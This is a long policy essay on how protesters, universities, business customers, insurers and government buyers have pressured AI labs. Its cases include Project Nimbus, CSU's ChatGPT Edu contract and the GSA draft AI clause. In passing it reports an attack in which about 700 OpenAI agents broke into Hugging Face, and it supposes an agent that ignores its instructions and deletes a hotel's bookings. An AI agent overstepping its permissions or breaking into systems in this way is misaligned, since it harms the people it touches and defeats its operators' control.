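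Google says the Nimbus contract is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads", in a statement quoted by KQED. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) reports that both the defence ministry and the military are Nimbus customers. Both statements could be true, since a military also needs computing for routine work such as payroll. But Google has acknowledged that it could not regularly screen how Israel uses the service, according to the Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel*. In the same article, the legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz says this sounds like "a blank check" for the Israeli military.

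Hundreds of workers have since signed letters and joined demonstrations. Google fired 28 employees after protests in 2024, and the contract continues. Pi and colleagues conclude that the contract's terms and Google's business interests made the protests "structurally ineffective".

The clause discourages giving in, because a company that broke the contract might owe damages. Google's managers faced a similar risk in 2026, when refusing the Pentagon's terms might have led to a designation.

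But the clause doesn't explain everything. With Maven, Google finished the work under its contract and then declined to renew. KQED reports that the Nimbus contract lasts seven years, so Google could make the same choice in 2028 if the term began at signing. Managers worried about a staff revolt could also have declined to bid. The employees wrote their letter after Google had won the tender, when it was too late to keep the clause out.

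### What 43 disputes show

These three cases are too few to show what usually happens. Pi and colleagues studied a broader set of 43 disputes. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", and added cases from news reports and two earlier academic studies. From these 87 candidates, they kept those in which identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, and stopped when further cases added no new kinds of dispute. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. The checkers disagreed with the first researcher on 12 cases, mostly because they had found more evidence, and settled these by discussion.

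The organisations responded in six ways:

1. **Denying responsibility.** Air Canada argued that a chatbot that had misled a passenger was "a separate legal entity".
2. **Denying or playing down the harm.** A vice president of an American eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot, which the charity later shut down.
3. **Limiting who can object, or how.** The Nimbus clause is one of the study's examples.
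4. **Defending the system.** Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" before his government abandoned it.
5. **Withholding information.** Idaho claimed that its Medicaid budget formula was a trade secret.
6. **Conceding a little, or slowly.** Arkansas made exceptions for people who sued over cuts to their home care, but resisted an audit of the algorithm behind the cuts.

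The study lists the outcomes of each case without adding them up. The totals are below, and many cases count more than once.

| Outcome | Cases out of 43 |
|---|---|
| The organisation abandoned the system or contract | 16 |
| A wider change in policy or practice | 15 |
| Compensation | 6 |
| Reversal of a harmful decision | 5 |
| A technical repair | 5 |
| Little or no change | 6 |
| Still unresolved, at least in part | 16 |

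In 26 of the 43 cases (60%), the organisation abandoned the system or there was a wider change. This isn't comparable with the 25% of boycotts that won a concession in King's study, because the 43 cases include lawsuits and regulators' investigations, and nearly all of them attracted press coverage or reached a court. A complaint that a company quietly ignored would probably not be in the sample.

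One of the two academic studies was also about how organisations abandon algorithms. Pi and colleagues cite it for 14 of their cases, and the organisation abandoned the system in eight of those (57%), compared with eight of the other 29 (28%). The overall total may therefore depend heavily on where the researchers looked for cases.

The totals also don't show whether a change lasted. Maven counts as both an abandonment and a wider change, and as settled within the same year, although Google dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025. San Francisco's facial recognition ban also counts as a wider change. The study discusses reversals, but someone reading only the outcomes would miss many of them.

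The study's comparisons between cases are more useful than its totals. Thirteen of the disputes ended in the year they began. It looks closely at four in which the organisation quickly backed down: the British exam grades, the eating disorders chatbot, a Korean chatbot that produced hate speech, and a Stanford algorithm that left frontline hospital staff out of the first round of Covid vaccinations. In all four, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to one organisation's decision, and the organisation had an easy alternative.

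Evidence of harm was not enough to make a company comply when nobody could enforce a decision against it. European regulators fined Clearview AI, which collected photos of people's faces from the internet, a total of €95.7 million between 2022 and 2024. The company has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction. By contrast, authors sued Anthropic over pirated books in a court that had jurisdiction over the company, and Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files.

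Two campaigns in the sample asked labs to stop or pause developing more powerful AI: the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and a 2025 hunger strike against Anthropic. Neither won a pause. Both asked the labs to give up their main business because of harm that had mostly not happened yet.

### Why some campaigns succeeded

| | Evidence of harm | Breach of existing terms | Freedom to stop | Result |
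|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | Published error rates and false matches | None needed | Yes | Companies limited sales after two years |
| Unit 8200 | Press reports, partly confirmed by company records | Yes | Yes | Microsoft disabled some services |
| Project Nimbus | Hard to obtain, because Google can't regularly screen use | None that Google has acknowledged | Reportedly not during the contract | The contract continues |

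Evidence helped, but its effect depended on what the company could do with it. Amazon acted two years after it saw the facial recognition tests. Microsoft moved much faster once it had evidence of a breach, because it could enforce a rule the customer had already accepted without writing a new policy or taking a position on the war. Cost also mattered in both cases, since neither Microsoft nor the facial recognition sellers gave up a large part of their business.

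An any-lawful-use clause would make a decision like Microsoft's much harder. If Unit 8200 had bought Azure on those terms, Microsoft would have had to show that the surveillance was illegal, not just that it broke the company's rules. Berger warns that security agencies may avoid private suppliers if companies cut them off more often. The agencies could also keep using those suppliers but insist on a clause like the one in Nimbus.

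## Universities as investors and as customers

Students and teachers who object to a technology company often pressure their own university, which may own shares in the company or buy its software. Campaigners sometimes use "divestment" to mean either selling the shares or ending the purchases. In April 2026, students at California State University (CSU) joined a protest to "divest from OpenAI", according to The Orion's *A dirty secret in disguise* (2026). They wanted the university to stop paying for ChatGPT, not to sell shares.

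Cancelling a contract reduces the company's revenue, whereas selling a share only transfers the share to another investor. In *Divesting University Endowments*, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2026) call selling investments on ethical grounds "endowment divestment" and keeping a university's teaching and research away from a company "academic dissociation".

### What divestment campaigns have asked for

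Recent campaigns have mostly targeted weapons makers and companies tied to Israel or immigration enforcement. They have repeatedly named Palantir, now the main company behind Maven. Palantir builds software for armies and immigration agencies but does not develop frontier models.

The University of San Francisco, a private university, agreed in 2024 to set up a task force on its investments in order to end a protest camp of more than 100 tents. A year later it said it would sell its direct holdings in Palantir, L3Harris, GE Aerospace and RTX, all of which protesters had named. According to Jewish Insider's *USF divests from Israel-related companies, denies connection to anti-Israel protests*, the four holdings made up less than 0.5% of its portfolio. The university said that it was only moving two separately managed accounts into mutual funds and index funds with similar strategies, and that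 the timing was largely coincidental.

The protest probably had some influence, since it led to the task force, but the students got very little. The university kept its rule that nobody may use the fund to promote a political agenda. It may still own small stakes in the four companies, because any fund that tracks the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, holds all four.

San Francisco State University, a public university in the same city, also agreed in 2024 to divest from four companies. A student activist listed them as Lockheed Martin, Caterpillar, Palantir and Leonardo.

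Larger universities have refused to divest. On 7 January 2026, a Yale committee that advises the trustees on ethical investment rejected proposals to divest from Palantir, oil companies and weapons makers, according to The College Fix's *Yale activists strike out on oil, Israel, and weapons divestment*.

In April 2026, about 75% of Berkeley students voted to ask the university's foundation to look into divesting from weapons manufacturers. Student leaders then said they had been unable to get a public meeting with the foundation. The College Fix's *UC Berkeley has no interest in weapons divestment* reports that the chancellor's chief of staff told them the foundation had "zero influence" over the company that invests its money, but that a university spokesman said this was untrue. The foundation evidently had some influence in 2020, when it announced that it would divest from oil and gas.

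The sums can be small. Cal Poly Humboldt, a CSU campus, estimated that its indirect holdings linked to defence or Israel were less than 1% of its endowment of about $54 million, or under about $540,000. According to Redheaded Blackbelt's *Students Dispute Cal Poly Humboldt’s Investment Claims After Siemens Hall Protest* (2026), students replied that the percentage was irrelevant and that they wanted a permanent ban on direct and indirect investment in military industries.

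None of these campaigns led a university to sell shares in a frontier lab. The closest attempt was at Columbia University in 2024, where students wanted the endowment to divest from Google, among other companies, over its work for Israel, but the university refused.

Until recently, universities also had few shares in AI labs that they could sell. Alphabet and Meta have traded publicly for years, but Anthropic and xAI's owner, SpaceX, listed only in 2026, and OpenAI is still private. A university might own part of a private lab through a venture capital fund, but investors usually can't leave such funds for years. Selling Alphabet shares is an imprecise way to object to an AI contract, because Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising.

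### Whether selling shares hurts a company

If a university sells $5 million of Alphabet shares, another investor pays for them, and Alphabet has as much cash as before.

The case for a financial effect rests on the cost of capital, which is the return investors demand before they will put money into a company. If some investors refuse to own a share, the others have to hold more of it than they would like. That exposes them to more of the company's particular risks, so they will only buy at a lower price. The company then raises less money the next time it issues shares. In a standard model of such a market,

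extra return demanded = price of risk × company's share of the market × variance of its own risk × d ÷ (1 − d)

Here d is the fraction of investors' money that belongs to investors who refuse to hold the company's shares. The price of risk is the extra return investors want for each unit of variance. The company's own risk is the part of its share price movement that is unrelated to movements in the rest of the market.

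Suppose a company makes up 1% of the stock market, the price of risk is 2, and the company's own risk has a volatility of 30% a year (a variance of 0.09). The first three terms then multiply to 0.18%. The table shows how much different boycotts would add to the yearly cost of raising $10 billion.

| Investors who refuse, by wealth | Extra return demanded | Added cost per year on $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
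| 1% | 0.002 percentage points | $180,000 |
| 10% | 0.02 points | $2 million |
| 50% | 0.18 points | $18 million |
| 80% | 0.72 points | $72 million |

American university endowments together hold nearly $1 trillion, according to Schanzenbach and Sitkoff. That is less than 1% of the value of the world's stock markets, and much of it isn't in shares. So even if every American university joined the boycott, the effect would be smaller than in the first row.

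The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen reached a similar result with real data in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). They estimated that existing ethical divestment changed the cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Ethical investors would have to hold over 80% of all investable wealth to change it by more than one percentage point. They also could not detect an effect when companies joined or left an index of ethical shares.

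In a 1999 study, Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found that even the campaign against apartheid, the usual counterexample, had little financial effect. They examined share prices around the announcements of new laws, shareholder pressure and corporate withdrawals from South Africa. The announcements had little discernible effect on companies that operated there or on South Africa's own markets, partly because most of the companies did so little business in the country. The study measured only market prices, so it can't show whether the campaign helped to isolate the South African government politically.

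Many supporters of divestment accept this and say its real purpose is to stigmatize companies. In a 2013 Oxford study of fossil fuel divestment, Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury argued that the direct effect on share prices would be small, but that a stigmatized company could lose customers, suppliers and recruits and face stricter laws. They noted that restrictive legislation had followed almost every earlier campaign they reviewed. This argument is better than the financial one, but the evidence for it is weak, because an industry that people already dislike will probably attract both divestment campaigns and new laws, even if neither causes the other.

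A lab might be more vulnerable to stigma than an oil company, because it depends on a small number of researchers, many of whom come from the universities where these campaigns take place. But a sale stigmatizes a lab only if it is public and clearly aimed at the lab. The University of San Francisco denied that its sale expressed disapproval, which would have removed most of the stigma.

Shareholders can also stay and vote. *Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares selling with voting in a mathematical model of companies that harm outsiders. In the model, when ethical investors sell, selfish investors buy the shares at a lower price, which undoes much of the effect. Voting avoids this problem. Investors with small stakes in many companies lose very little if one company gives up some profit, so even a slight concern for others will lead them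 to vote for the cleaner policy. Voting therefore produces the best outcome for society if most investors care at least slightly. If most are purely selfish, the ethical minority will lose every vote, and selling works better, though still imperfectly.

The model only holds if votes decide what the company does, which is not true at most frontier labs. Anthropic's co-founders control a majority of general shareholder votes, and Alphabet's founders and Meta's chief executive have majority control through shares with extra votes. A university that kept its shares and voted against a military contract would lose even if every outside investor agreed with it.

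### Why universities rarely divest

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff studied American universities' past divestments from South Africa, tobacco, companies linked to the war in Darfur, and fossil fuels. They found that universities have generally not divested broadly, even from South Africa under apartheid, contrary to popular belief. Most large endowments have a narrow policy that allows divestment from something morally abhorrent, but they have rarely used it.

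The law is one reason a university might not divest. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff read it as allowing a university to divest on ethical grounds only if doing so serves its charitable purpose and the effect on the portfolio is reasonable in light of that purpose. For most secular universities, that purpose is research and education. They suggest asking whether the university could lawfully have spent its own money on the same cause. Trustees who get this wrong may have to pay for the losses themselves. Divesting has also become more expensive, because most endowments now use outside managers, who would have to change their funds or be replaced.

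University leaders do not always apply the law consistently. In March 2021 Harvard's president, Lawrence Bacow, said its fossil fuel investments were consistent with its duties as a fiduciary, someone who manages money on behalf of others. Six months later he said such investments were not prudent. The change suggests that trustees have more room for judgement than they sometimes tell protesters.

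Divesting from a lab over its military work would be especially hard to defend under this reading. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff think divestment for moral abhorrence could be lawful if government action had established a clear public policy against the conduct. But American policy favors military AI work, since the Pentagon asked the labs for these contracts.

A university's duty to maximise investment returns doesn't oblige it to subscribe to ChatGPT, and it can cancel for reasons such as cost or poor quality. Campaigners should therefore find it easier to persuade a university to cancel a contract than to sell shares. The biggest attempt so far to get a contract cancelled was at CSU.

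### The California State University contract

California State University is the largest public four-year university system in the United States, with about 470,000 students and 63,000 staff on 22 campuses. On 17 January 2025 it signed a contract with OpenAI for ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT with extra privacy and security features. It paid almost $17 million for 18 months and did not invite competing bids. The vice president of the Cal State Student Association learned of the deal from the press release in February, according to CalMatters' *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026).

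CSU said it wanted to prepare students for work and give them equal access to AI, whether or not they could afford it. The administration also saw "a huge branding opp[ortunity]", according to an internal planning document that NPR obtained (*This big university system is embracing AI*).

Opposition grew because the university was cutting jobs and courses at the same time. Martha Kenney and Martha Lincoln, both professors at San Francisco State, started a petition demanding that CSU not renew the contract, that it spend the savings on protecting jobs, and that it share decisions about AI with staff and students. They delivered it to the university's leaders in January 2026.

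By March, more than 3,000 people had signed, including more than 1,600 CSU staff, students and alumni, according to *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). More than 250 of the CSU signatories signed in the two days after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal. On 23 April, students protested on more than ten campuses. At Chico State, they used a megaphone to tell passers-by that "you can still cheat for free", according to The Orion's *CSU-wide protest against OpenAI comes to Chico State* (2026).

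CSU announced on 19 May that it would renew the contract for three years at $13 million a year. Ed Clark, its chief information officer, said the petition did not reflect the community's overall views and that an advisory committee of students, faculty and staff had unanimously recommended renewal.

Clark also cited a survey from autumn 2025 that more than 94,000 people had answered. Both sides could find support in it:

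- About 64% of students said AI had helped their learning, and 35% said it had harmed it.
- About 65% of students and 59% of faculty doubted that AI was benefiting education overall.
- More than three-quarters of students and faculty worried about its effects on creativity, job security and the environment.

The survey had no question about whether CSU should pay for ChatGPT, so it doesn't settle the argument about the contract. Only about 18% of the university's students and staff took part. Clark was right that the petition represented few people, since its 1,600 signatures equal about 0.3% of CSU's students and staff. But the administration had a much larger survey and did not use it to find out what other students and staff thought of the contract.

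The survey also shows that a cancellation might have changed little. About 84% of students used ChatGPT, but only a quarter of those used the university's version, and the vast majority used the free one. If the respondents were typical, fewer than 100,000 students were using the version CSU had bought. Most of the other ChatGPT users would have kept using it whatever the university decided.

The $13 million contract was worth less than 0.1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which was about $20 billion by the end of 2025. It was more valuable to OpenAI as advertising, because CSU is its largest university customer, and as a way to reach future subscribers. AAUP, the American professors' association, published an essay citing a *New York Times* report that OpenAI saw the students as potential lifelong customers. A public cancellation would therefore have hurt OpenAI more through embarrassment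 than through lost revenue.

### What CSU got from the renewal

CSU did get better terms. It can now cancel each year if it gives notice, and the contract covers 675,000 users instead of 500,000, according to LAist. The price per person also fell 41%, from about $2.71 a month under the first contract to about $1.60 under the renewal. The $2.71 is an average, because the first contract covered 40,000 people for about six months and 500,000 for the next twelve.

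The protests may have helped CSU's negotiators by making a cancellation look possible, but there is no direct evidence of this. A larger, longer contract normally gets a discount, and OpenAI had good reason to keep its best-known university customer.

Protests resumed in the autumn. Students rallied at Chico State on 14 October as part of demonstrations across the state (Vasek 2026, *‘OpenAI is a scam’*). San Diego State students protested on 20 October (Hyson 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*). CSU still had the contract. The yearly option to cancel gives the protesters a decision to try to influence, probably in the first half of 2027, since the renewal began in July.

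The faculty union has also tried to change how CSU uses AI. It filed a formal complaint that the university had not negotiated over the effects on working conditions, and in contract talks it asked for a right to refuse new classroom technology. It backed a state bill to stop CSU from replacing faculty with generative AI. By June the bill was close to passing the legislature with no opposition from lawmakers, according to *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (Zinshteyn, 2026). All of these measures would restrict CSU as an employer, but none would restrict how OpenAI runs ChatGPT.

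### Whether anyone asked for a safer model

The protesters wanted to end the contract partly for safety reasons. Action Network's petition *Cancel ChatGPT Edu. Invest in Humans* warns that ChatGPT Edu is dangerous to students' mental health. EdSource's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI* reports that Lincoln said the product was "suspected to be very dangerous to a percent of its users", and that another professor cited lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for suicides and psychological harm.

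But the petition asked CSU's chancellor to stop buying OpenAI's chatbot. It did not ask OpenAI to change the model, nor did it request new safeguards, independent tests or figures on how often students in distress use the chatbot. According to Golden Gate Xpress, a separate assembly of students and staff at San Francisco State wanted oversight of the AI budget, which is also a demand on the university.

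The petition's organisers had considered compromise and rejected it. *Paying the Costs of AI Centrism* (Lincoln and Kenney, 2026) argues that promises of "responsible use" make the technology seem normal without addressing the objections to it. For people who oppose data centres' use of energy and water, or OpenAI's military work, Lincoln and Kenney write, "refusing it is the only option". This position is consistent, but it gave OpenAI no reason to improve ChatGPT, since the protesters would have opposed the contract whatever safeguards the product had.

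Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor at Cal State Maritime, drew the opposite conclusion from the same worries, telling EdSource that concerns about false answers and mental health are "precisely why we need faculty and institutions in the conversation". OpenAI might well listen to a customer with half a million users. However, CSU has not announced that it requested or obtained any change to the model, so the benefits of staying in the conversation are still hypothetical.

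OpenAI has not announced any change to ChatGPT or to its Pentagon contract in response to the CSU campaign. It amended the Pentagon terms in March, but in response to a much wider protest. Only changes to the price, the number of users and the right to cancel can be traced to negotiations in the CSU dispute.

The University of California, a separate system that includes Berkeley and UCLA, made its own agreement with OpenAI in November 2026. It will pay $1.2 million for a year from 1 December, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). The faculty's Academic Council had raised concerns in October, and its chair complained that the faculty senate learned of the final decision an hour before the public did. The council said its members disagreed about the deal but all objected to how the university had made the decision.

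The university announced the deal on 19 November, three days after California's attorney general sued OpenAI for allegedly endangering the public. The lawsuit concerned the July attack in which about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The university went ahead with a supplier whose safety its own state government was challenging in court, though it had presumably been negotiating for months and may have seen no connection between the attack and a chatbot for students.

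### Universities' own AI systems

Some universities are trying to depend less on the labs. The University of California and the state's community colleges are discussing whether to expand their own alternatives, according to CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). They want to save money and avoid risks to their data. Neither reason is an objection to how the labs deploy their models, but the labs could lose sales just as they would if the universities did object.

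How much a lab loses depends on what the university builds. The University of Michigan launched its own chatbot service in 2023, but it relied on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, so OpenAI still had the business. UC San Diego runs its TritonGPT assistant on computers at its own supercomputer centre. If a university does this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it pays the lab nothing per question.

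A working chatbot of its own would give a university more bargaining power than a petition does, because the university could cancel its contract with a lab without taking AI away from its students. But the university would also have to do the safety work itself. It would have to watch for misuse and add filters quickly, as a lab can on its own service, and have safeguards in place before a student in crisis turns to the chatbot.

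## What business and public buyers ask for, and what they get

California State University got a lower price and a yearly right to cancel from OpenAI, but no announced change to the model. Companies have more bargaining power than a university because they supply most of Anthropic's revenue and a large share of OpenAI's. The labs would have good reason to listen if companies demanded safer models, but so far companies have mostly demanded protection for themselves.

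### How a company buys a model

Suppose a hotel chain wants a chatbot to answer its guests' questions. Its security team starts by sending the AI lab a questionnaire about where the lab stores data, which employees can read it, and how soon the lab would report a security breach. The lab answers many of these questions by handing over a report from an outside auditor.

Dunmore's lawyers then check the contract for who owns the chatbot's answers, who pays if somebody sues over them, and the most the lab could owe. A large chain can negotiate these terms, but a small one usually has to accept the standard ones with a click. After signing, Dunmore may have a right to audit the lab, but it will probably just read the outside auditor's next report.

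Dunmore will also test whether the chatbot invents room rates or insults guests, because either would drive away customers. Nobody at Dunmore is responsible for asking whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody there could judge the answer. A lab's safety framework is supposed to deal with that kind of danger, but a purchase can go through all four stages without anyone opening it.

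In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, surveyed 100 chief information officers. It found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability when choosing a model. "Security" here mostly means the security of the buyer's own data.

### What business customers have won

Business customers are the most likely reason the labs promise not to train on their data. Until 1 March 2023, OpenAI could use what customers sent through its API to improve its models. It then stopped doing so unless the customer agreed. "Customers clearly want us not to train on their data," Sam Altman told CNBC in May, adding that OpenAI had changed its plans. Samsung restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT that spring, after some had pasted in confidential source code. This came too late to have caused the March decision, but OpenAI was evidently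 right that companies worried about their data.

Consumers have had less success with the same demand. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on chats from its consumer plans unless users opted out. It exempted its business, government and API customers from the change.

Some customers also wanted labs to keep their data for less time. OpenAI normally stores API requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but it offers approved customers "zero data retention", under which it keeps nothing after the model has answered. In May 2025, a court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, but the order did not affect customers with zero retention. Zero retention also makes abuse harder to detect. A lab can still screen each request as it arrives, but without records it can't go back and notice that forty harmless-looking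 questions from one customer add up to a plan for an attack.

In February 2025 OpenAI began offering business and education customers data storage in Europe. European privacy law was probably as important a cause as customer demand, since many customers wanted the storage to help them comply with that law.

Competition quickly led AI companies to offer copyright indemnity, a promise to pay a customer's legal costs and damages. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued over the output of its AI assistants, and said that customers had been asking about the risk. Google followed in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December. Microsoft's promise applied only to customers who used the product's built-in filters, which gave them a reason to leave those safeguards on.

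The labs have also obtained certificates. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for how organisations should manage the risks of their AI. An auditor checks that the company has procedures for finding and handling risks and follows them. The standard does not set a level of danger at which a lab must hold a model back. The evidence that customers prompted this certification is circumstantial, but a lab can use the certificate to answer part of every security questionnaire, which is a good commercial reason to get one.

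These gains are more binding than most of what protesters have won, because they are contract terms and a customer can sue over a breach. The promise on training data has also outlasted several of the labs' public pledges on safety. But all these contract terms protect the customer's secrets, budget or legal position, and none requires a lab to test a model for dangerous capabilities or delay its release.

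### Customers who want looser safeguards

Some customers want a model that refuses less, often for good reasons. A company that moderates violent posts needs a model that will read them, and a bank's security team may want one that attacks the bank's own systems.

Labs and their resellers have usually responded by vetting customers instead of loosening the rules for everyone. Microsoft lets approved customers of its cloud service weaken the content filters on OpenAI's models, or switch off the storage and human review of their requests. Anthropic took a similar approach with Mythos, offering it for defensive work before any general release. Vetting is a sensible compromise, but it depends on the lab correctly judging who the customer is and what they will do. The Pentagon wanted a broader right to use models for any lawful purpose without asking the lab each time.

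### Why buyers pay for some safeguards and not others

A company that cares only about its own costs will pay for a safeguard when

reduction in the chance of harm × the company's own loss > price of the safeguard

Suppose the lab offers Dunmore two safeguards. One is extra protection for guests' records, which would halve a 2% yearly chance of a leak that would cost Dunmore $30 million. The other is a set of tests to make the model harder to use in a catastrophic attack. The tests would cost the lab $5 million a year, which it would split equally among its 1,000 business customers. They would cut the yearly chance of an attack from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. An attack would cost the world $100 billion, including $5 million in cancelled bookings at Dunmore.

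| | Protecting guests' records | Testing for catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly price to Dunmore | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Yearly value to Dunmore | $300,000 | $500 |
| Dunmore's decision | Buy | Refuse |
| Yearly value to everyone | At least $300,000 | $10 million |

The tests are worth twice what they cost, but Dunmore is right to refuse them if it considers only its own interests. It would also do better to let other customers pay, since it benefits either way. Organising the customers would not solve the problem. If all 1,000 had as much at stake as Dunmore, the tests would be worth only $500,000 to them together, a tenth of the price. The rest of the damage falls on people outside the deal, which economists call an externality.

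The argument is weaker when a failure would hurt the buyer as well as the public. An AI agent that ignores its instructions and deletes Dunmore's bookings hurts Dunmore first, so hotels, banks and hospitals should all be willing to pay for agents that stay within their permissions, which would also help the public. Some companies may also refuse to deal with a lab they consider reckless, as some individuals did when they left ChatGPT. But neither motive gives a buyer much reason to ask about attacks that strangers might carry out with the same model.

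### Insurers are backing away

Insurers might have supplied some of the missing pressure, but many are trying to avoid covering AI risks. Insurers lose money when accidents happen, so a fire insurer may charge less for a building with sprinklers. An insurer that covered AI risks could likewise charge less to companies using well-tested models, which would give labs a commercial reason to test them.

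Ordinary liability policies never mentioned AI, so they may have covered it by default. As Fenwick, a law firm, explains, insurers are now stating where they stand, more often by excluding AI than by agreeing to cover it. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, released three optional exclusions for generative AI with a January 2026 date. Insurance Journal (2026) describes what each removes from a company's general liability policy:

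- The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel.
- A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- The third excludes injury and damage under the cover for a company's products and finished work.

If Dunmore's chatbot told a guest that a dish contained no nuts and the guest became seriously ill, an insurer using the broadest wording could refuse to pay. That wording defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", which covers a great deal of software, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies even when a company fails to notice that someone else's material came from AI.

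*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force, and that no state-licensed insurer had a standard product to replace the lost cover. The count doesn't show how many businesses hold policies with these exclusions. A think tank's September report found that the market was split and that many policies still did not mention AI (Rosanes, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, 2026).

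Insurers have reason to worry about AI-related lawsuits, which rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in *Insurance Journal*. The largest groups of cases it lists concerned patents, copyright and privacy. Business customers have asked labs to take on similar risks, which helps explain why they fought for indemnities.

In principle, exclusions could make buyers more demanding. If Dunmore must pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself, it has more reason to insist on a reliable model or a bigger indemnity. But companies can't react to a gap in their cover unless they know about it, and most have not checked, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). An insurer that excludes AI also loses its reason to care whether the model is safe.

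Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard wording, defends it by arguing that without exclusions, insurers "might just walk away from the risk". John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, expects insurers to adopt exclusions rapidly but thinks some will cover AI for an extra premium. Those insurers would have a reason to ask how a model was tested, but they would care only about claims against their customers, which leaves out most of the damage in Dunmore's example.

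### "Unbiased AI" in federal contracts

A government buys on behalf of the public, so it has more reason than a business to consider harm to third parties. But the US government has used its civilian purchasing mainly for other purposes, such as protecting its own data and keeping out what the Trump administration calls "woke AI".

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles": truth-seeking, which means accuracy and admitting uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, turned the order into purchasing rules that December in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The rules remain in force until December 2027, unless the budget office extends them. They do not bind national security systems, although the memo encourages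 agencies to apply them there.

Under these rules, every new contract for a language model must require compliance with the principles. An agency must ask the seller for four things:

1. The developer's usage policy.
2. A model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found.
3. Guides for users.
4. A way for users to report answers that break the principles.

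The agency can also ask for information such as the kinds of output that filters block, the results of tests for political bias, and any changes made to comply with another country's regulations. If the seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. In May, a Department of Energy (2026) letter applied the rules to the department's own purchasing.

Besides fewer limits, this demand includes a model that tells the truth and admits what it doesn't know, which almost everyone wants, and a card that lists the model's risks, which is useful to any buyer. In a footnote, Vought also allows agencies to use these documents more broadly when they compare offers, if they announce the criteria in advance. An agency could therefore give extra points to a lab with better tests for dangerous capabilities, but the rules don't require it to, and the stated purpose of the documents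 is to check for bias.

### The clause that would have overridden labs' policies

The General Services Administration (GSA) went much further in a draft AI clause published on 6 March 2026, a week after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), by the law firm Burr & Forman, describes the draft as following the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The rest of the government can buy through contracts the GSA negotiates, so its standard terms apply to a very large number of suppliers.

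GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's or developer's "discretionary policies", and would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms.

Suppose a benefits agency wanted a model to decide, without human review, which disabled people should lose their payments. If the lab's usage policy banned such decisions, the draft would have let the agency ignore the ban as long as the law allowed them. The lab would probably have had to remove a filter that enforced the ban. But the draft also stated that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers it learns in training, so the model could still have refused because of its training. In that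 respect, the draft was less demanding than the Pentagon document that sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI.

The same nine pages also added protections. Suppliers could not train on government data, had to delete it when the contract ended and had to report security incidents within 72 hours. Although the government wanted to be able to override a lab's limits, it also required suppliers to warn it within seven days of finding that a change had weakened the service's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" in ways that affected lawful use.

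### Why GSA retreated

Industry objected at once to the draft's breadth, its ban on foreign components, the unlimited licence and the informal way GSA was making the rule, according to Jenner & Block (2026). GSA delayed the clause and published a new version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new licence was limited to each contract's purposes and scope and to the product's commercially available features. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence.

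The suppliers asked for this change and got it within about three months, so their objections are the most likely cause. GSA's draft was hard to carry out, so the change doesn't show that GSA had come to respect the labs' safety policies. Baker Botts, another law firm, gave the example of a 200-person company that sells document software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to guarantee that the lab behind its software obeyed every part of the clause, even though it had bought the model under a standard agreement it couldn't negotiate. The Pentagon, by contrast, was dealing directly with a handful of labs, so it could insist on its terms with each one.

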